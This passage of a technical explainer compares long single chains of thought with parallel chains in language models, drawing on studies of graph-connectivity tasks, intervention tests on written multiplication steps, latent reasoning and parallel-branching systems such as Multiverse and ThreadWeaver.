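In *Let Me Think!* (2025), Mirtaheri, Edelman and colleagues made this comparison on a task about networks. The prompt lists the links of a network in random order. The network has two separate parts with the same shape, and the model has to say which of two target nodes is connected to a starting node. Exactly one is, so guessing succeeds half the time.

In the simplest version, each part is a single line of nodes. Suppose each line has ten nodes, and each written step reveals the neighbours of one node. A model that starts at one end and follows the links needs at most nine steps. With only four steps, it can do no better than guess, whichever nodes it picks. Each line has nine links, and each step reveals at most two of them, so four steps cover at most eight of the nine positions along the lines. At the remaining position, the model has seen neither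 line's link, so the two lines could cross over there without changing anything it saw. Taking a majority vote over many of these short chains doesn't help, because voting amplifies a slight lean towards the right answer, and on average these chains have none.

This argument assumes that a written step can look up only a node's neighbours, which Mirtaheri and colleagues find plausible but do not prove. They also prove a less precise result about actual transformers, assuming a standard conjecture about TC⁰. One chain whose length grows polynomially with the network can solve the task, but a vote over polynomially many chains of fixed length stays close to guessing on some networks. This is because a shallow circuit can compute chains of fixed length, and the vote adds only one majority gate.

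### Why splitting the budget can be so expensive

A more demanding version uses "bridge graphs", in which the route passes through a series of junctions. Each junction offers a short path to the next junction, a long path and a dead end. From the second junction on, there is also a way back along whichever path the model did not take. A model that can't see where the paths lead has to guess, so its chance of taking the short path at all $d$ junctions is

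$$p = \frac{1}{3} \times \left(\frac{1}{4}\right)^{d-1}$$

or 1 in 48 for three junctions and 1 in 768 for five. If a chain has room for only the shortest route, every guess has to be right. A longer chain can back out of a dead end and carry on. By this formula, about 110 short chains give a 90% chance that at least one finds the shortest route through three junctions, but five junctions require about 1,770. Each further junction multiplies the number of short chains by four, while a single chain that can backtrack only has to grow by the length of another stretch of searching.

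Mirtaheri and colleagues trained small four-layer transformers on three kinds of chain, with the same number of training tokens for each. With five junctions, the model trained on shortest routes never produced a valid route. The model trained on routes that could include the long paths but not dead ends produced one 11% of the time. The model trained on complete searches, including the dead ends, always succeeded. The researchers then trained the second type of model further on its own successful chains. With three junctions, its success rate rose from 21% to 92% in four rounds, and its chains grew longer as it learned to backtrack.

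Three open reasoning models with 32 billion parameters showed a similar pattern on a smaller network. They performed at chance without a chain and very accurately with a long one, and adding votes hardly helped when the chains were too short. However, they needed about a thousand tokens to do better than chance, and many of those tokens described how they would approach the problem. Part of this threshold therefore reflects the length of that introduction rather than the number of dependent steps.

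The benefit of extra length is less clear once chains are already long. For the small models, one longer chain beat several shorter ones at every fixed total of tokens. But Mirtaheri and colleagues write in their discussion that parallel chains eventually become the better use of tokens, because extra length brings diminishing returns.

The short chains need an exponential amount of computation because they cannot exchange results, so this also doesn't mean that the task needs a long series of steps. If one helper started at each node of a ten-node line and they could share results, they would find the end in four rounds. By combining their results, each helper would learn which node lies two links further on, then four, then eight. The helpers must communicate, but the number of rounds grows only with the logarithm of the line's length.

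### The same budget on ordinary benchmarks

On ordinary benchmarks the difference is much smaller, and sometimes it reverses. In *The Sequential Edge*, Sharma and Chopra (2025) tested five open models on three benchmarks, comparing a vote among independent chains with chains that built on the model's earlier attempts. Both methods used the same number of tokens. Building on earlier attempts was more accurate in 95.6% of the configurations.

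*Scaling Reasoning Tokens via RL and Parallel Thinking* (2026) reports a smaller advantage in competitive programming for refining one solution over making independent attempts. A single attempt of about 60,000 tokens solved roughly 34% of the problems. With 160,000 tokens, repeatedly checking and refining one solution raised this to about 49%, and independent attempts raised it to about 45%, nearly three quarters of the gain from refinement. Refinement stayed ahead at every budget but eventually levelled off, and the best results came from running up to 16 refined attempts in parallel.

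Other studies found that parallel chains did better. In *Does Thinking More always Help?* (2025), small distilled versions of DeepSeek-R1 had 16,000 tokens for each problem, and independent chains were about 22% more accurate than a single chain extended by telling the model to wait and think more. In *ParaThinker* (2025), a vote among parallel chains could exceed the accuracy at which a single chain stopped improving, with the same total number of tokens.

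These results are compatible if lengthening a chain helps only while useful steps remain. A model refining a solution can test and correct a complete attempt, but a model that has to continue after it has finished may gain nothing, or may replace a correct answer with a wrong one. The advantage of one long chain should therefore shrink once the chain is long enough to contain the whole solution.

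Independent chains can also waste tokens by repeating one another. In *DeepPrune* (2025), four reasoning models wrote 16 chains for each problem, and on average more than 80% of the pairs of chains reached the same answer. High accuracy alone can produce this much agreement. If a model is right 90% of the time on every problem, at least 81% of pairs would match even if the chains had nothing else in common. Branching within a single solution has a different risk. According to *Native Parallel Reasoner* (2025), an error in the overall plan spreads to many branches.

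All these comparisons are too coarse to measure how the steps within a solution depend on one another. Each parallel chain was long enough to contain a complete solution, so the tests mainly show whether a model does better on a second attempt when it can read the first.

### Changing a written number

A more direct test is to change one intermediate result and see what the model writes next. As mentioned earlier, models that read a false value in their own chain tend to calculate from it. *Chain-of-Thought Tokens are Computer Program Variables* applied this test to a small Qwen model that the experimenters had trained to multiply four-digit numbers in writing. They replaced one number in each chain with a random one, deleted everything after it and had the model continue. They counted a case as a success only if the model produced exactly the result that followed from the altered number.

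The model did so in 7,383 of 9,999 cases. In one of them, the experimenters changed a carry from 2 to 4 while the model was multiplying 8,493 by 7, and it wrote 59,471 instead of 59,451. The failures were of several kinds:

| What happened after the change | Cases |
|---|---|
| The model followed the new value throughout | 7,383 |
| It took a shortcut that bypassed the value | 1,291 |
| It added the partial products incorrectly | 767 |
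| A partial product didn't match its own digits | 496 |
| Other errors, including copying | 62 |

The shortcuts occurred mostly when one of the factors was 0 or 1. When multiplying 7,967 by 1,000, for instance, the model worked through the digits in writing, and altering a carry changed the next digit as expected. But the model still wrote the usual product, apparently by copying 7,967 from the question. Some of the written steps therefore did not affect the answer, even in a chain that follows a strict procedure.

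According to the survey by Pan and colleagues, Cabannes and colleagues found in 2024 that training models on chains of thought produces "iteration heads", attention heads that retrieve the latest written result for use in the next step.

If altering a number changes a model's answer, the model uses that number, but it may not need it. A model can rely on written results even when the task has a shallow solution, as it did with the running totals for parity. The multiplication model had also trained on thousands of chains in this exact format, which probably made it rely on them more than a general-purpose model would.

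An unchanged answer is just as ambiguous. The model may not have used the altered number, or it may have corrected the error or found the same information elsewhere in the chain. To show that a step is necessary, experimenters have to remove both the written result and any other way for the model to work it out.

Another experiment in the same paper comes closer to this by reducing how often the model could write a result. The task was to find the path through a grid of numbers with the largest sum, moving only right or down. Normally the model recorded the best sum for every square, and each sum took one comparison and one addition. When it recorded fewer squares, each new value could take up to three rounds of comparing and adding. The model still handled values of one or two digits well, but its accuracy on larger values dropped almost to zero. Linear probes could decode the next value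 only from about layer 20 onwards.

The step-communication account predicts that longer gaps between written results will cause errors. But three rounds should fit within the layers of a modern model, and the size of the numbers would not matter if depth were the only limit. The model may not have learned to do several of these operations in one pass, or it may have had too little room to work on large numbers.

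### Steps that help in training but not afterwards

In *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?*, Dilgren and Wiegreffe (2026) found a case where intermediate steps seemed to matter during training but not when the model answered. They trained versions of GPT-2 Small on ProsQA, a set of logic questions that take three to six deductions. The version that wrote out its steps scored 74.2%, no better than the version that answered directly, which scored 76.0%. A version called Coconut, which feeds activation vectors back into the model in place of written words, scored 98.0%.

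Coconut feeds its vectors back in as input, which should let it carry out long series of dependent operations. But when Dilgren and Wiegreffe cut the hidden steps short on logic questions, models of this type often gave the same answers, sometimes even with no hidden steps. Dilgren and Wiegreffe suggest that either the questions were too easy to require the steps or the training method had produced the improvement. On ProsQA, the training method is the more likely explanation because the direct model scored much lower, as expected under the learnability account. On school word problems, by contrast, written steps raised GPT-2's accuracy from 16.8% to 41.6%.

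### Counting steps and measuring depth

A chain with many steps may have only a few levels of dependence. One word problem in that study is to find how long Carmen spent on puzzles if she solved three crosswords at 10 minutes each and eight sudokus at 5 minutes each.

| Written step | Results it needs |
|---|---|
| 10 × 3 = 30 | None |
| 5 × 8 = 40 | None |
| 30 + 40 = 70 | 30 and 40 |

The solution has three steps, but the first two can happen at the same time, so the longest series of dependent steps has only two. The running example, (7 + 5) × 3 − 4, also takes three steps in the usual order, but each step after the first depends on the one before.

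*A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (Xu and Sato, 2026) makes this distinction precise with a *computation graph*. Each input or operation is a node, and an arrow runs from each node to every operation that uses its value. The graph's *size* is its number of nodes. Its *depth* is the largest number of operations on any route that follows the arrows from an input to the final result.

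As Li and colleagues did for circuits, they prove that a model can evaluate such a graph by writing one result per step, so the number of steps is proportional to the graph's size. A model that repeatedly feeds its activation vectors back in can evaluate all the nodes at each level together, so the number of rounds is proportional only to the graph's depth. This requires a much larger model, because the vectors have to hold many results at once.

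A solution's size can be much larger than its depth. If Carmen had solved eight kinds of puzzle, the solution would have eight multiplications and seven additions, or 15 steps in all. The multiplications could all be done at once and the additions in three rounds of pairs, for a depth of four. A long chain is therefore poor evidence that a problem needs much serial depth. In this example, most of the written results are stored until the model uses them, which is the kind of help the interference-avoidance account describes.

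The number of steps in Xu and Sato's proof is enough but not always the smallest possible, and another method for the same problem may have a different depth.

### How much of a chain could run in parallel

Researchers who want models to reason faster have looked for independent steps in real chains. In *Multiverse*, Yang, An and colleagues (2025) examined long chains by DeepSeek R1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking. More than 98% contained branches that could run in parallel, about seven per chain on average. In one example, the model had to find how many times each prime divides 20!, the product of the numbers from 1 to 20. It worked out 18 for 2, then 8 for 3, then 4 for 5, although none of these depends on the others.

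The number of branches says little about how much of the text they contain. Yang and colleagues trained a model with 32 billion parameters to mark independent branches and write them simultaneously. If $T$ is the total number of tokens and $P$ the number on the longest path, counting only the longest branch wherever the text splits, then the share of the text that lies off this path is

$$1 - \frac{P}{T}$$

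On four benchmarks, the ratio $T/P$ was between 1.15 and 1.18, so only 13% to 15% of the text was off the longest path. Accuracy stayed within about a point of that of a model trained on the same material in sequential form.

Lian, Wang and colleagues (2025) provide the best-controlled comparison in *ThreadWeaver*. They trained two versions of Qwen3-8B with reinforcement learning on the same mathematics problems, one to reason sequentially and the other to branch when useful. Average accuracy on six benchmarks was almost identical, at 72.2% for the sequential version and 71.9% for the branching one. Speed-up here means the ratio between the two models' longest paths, averaged over problems.

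| Benchmark | Sequential length (tokens) | Longest path with branching | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | 24,600 | 24,000 | 1.03 |
| AIME 2024 | 19,400 | 16,900 | 1.14 |
| AMC 2023 | 13,800 | 12,000 | 1.16 |
| OlympiadBench | 15,200 | 12,800 | 1.21 |
| MATH-500 | 7,200 | 6,400 | 1.23 |
| Minerva Math | 10,600 | 7,300 | 1.53 |

The longest chains, on AIME 2025, gained almost nothing from branching, while the shorter ones on Minerva Math gained most. Lian and colleagues attribute the Minerva gains to the independent calculations or checks in many of its problems. Longer chains, then, do not necessarily contain more independent steps. Speed-ups varied even more between individual problems, reaching up to 3.56 times.

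A branching model may write more text than a sequential model, so the length of its longest path should be compared with the sequential model's output. On AIME 2024, the branching model wrote about 21,100 tokens, with 16,900 on the longest path, a ratio of 1.25. But the sequential model used only 19,400 tokens, so that ratio overstates the saving.

The same caution applies to the ratio of about 1.7 that Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report in *Parason*. Before reinforcement learning, their model had a ratio of 1.27 and a longest path of 14,100 tokens. One of the trained versions reached a ratio of 1.71, but its longest path grew to 15,700 tokens. Total text increased by about half, so the higher ratio came from additional branches rather than a shorter path. Average accuracy rose from 78.3% to 80.4%. On AIME 2024, running the branches at the same time was 1.38 to 1.62 times as fast as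 running them one after another, and the hardest problems were about as parallel as the easiest.

Zhang and colleagues distinguish subtasks, whose results are all needed, from trials, which are alternative attempts at the same thing. For example, a model that has to make 24 from 6, 9, 9 and 10 may try many combinations before it finds 9 × 10 ÷ 6 + 9. Trials made up 65.5% of the parallelizable steps in DeepSeek-V4's chains for Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very difficult questions, and 58.1% on an easier set of mathematics problems. Many steps in hard problems may therefore be independent because the model is trying alternatives, not because the problem has separate parts.

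These proportions depend heavily on the definitions and questions used. Yang and colleagues classified about a fifth of the branches in DeepSeek R1's chains as alternative attempts, whereas Zhang and colleagues classified 69% to 74% of the same model's parallelizable steps as trials. Even a clearly labelled trial may not be fully independent of earlier ones, since a failed attempt can suggest what to try next.

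The speed-ups probably understate how much could run in parallel. The systems split text only where they have learned to, and ThreadWeaver doesn't allow branches within branches. A language model also writes every branch one token at a time, including words that don't state a result. So although 85% of the text lies on the longest path, the share of steps that depend on one another may be smaller.

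### Hiding the steps from one another

The experiment proposed earlier would use an attention mask to keep the model from attending to other steps as it writes each one. Multiverse has such a mask. While the model writes a branch, it cannot attend to the other branches, but it can attend to all of them once they are finished. ThreadWeaver gets the same separation by generating each branch in a separate request.

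However, both systems hide steps from one another only when a person or a model has already judged those steps to be independent. For Multiverse, a language model rewrote the training examples so that no branch referred to another. The nearly unchanged accuracy suggests that these judgements were mostly right. It can't show which of the three accounts is correct, because all three predict that hiding independent steps from one another will do little harm.

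The proposed experiment would also apply the mask to steps that depend on one another, such as those for a series of shuffles. Multiverse, ThreadWeaver and Parason did not test this, because they aimed to save time. Their models also choose where to branch, so they can keep dependent steps together. When they do, their accuracy does not show how much separating those steps would hurt performance.
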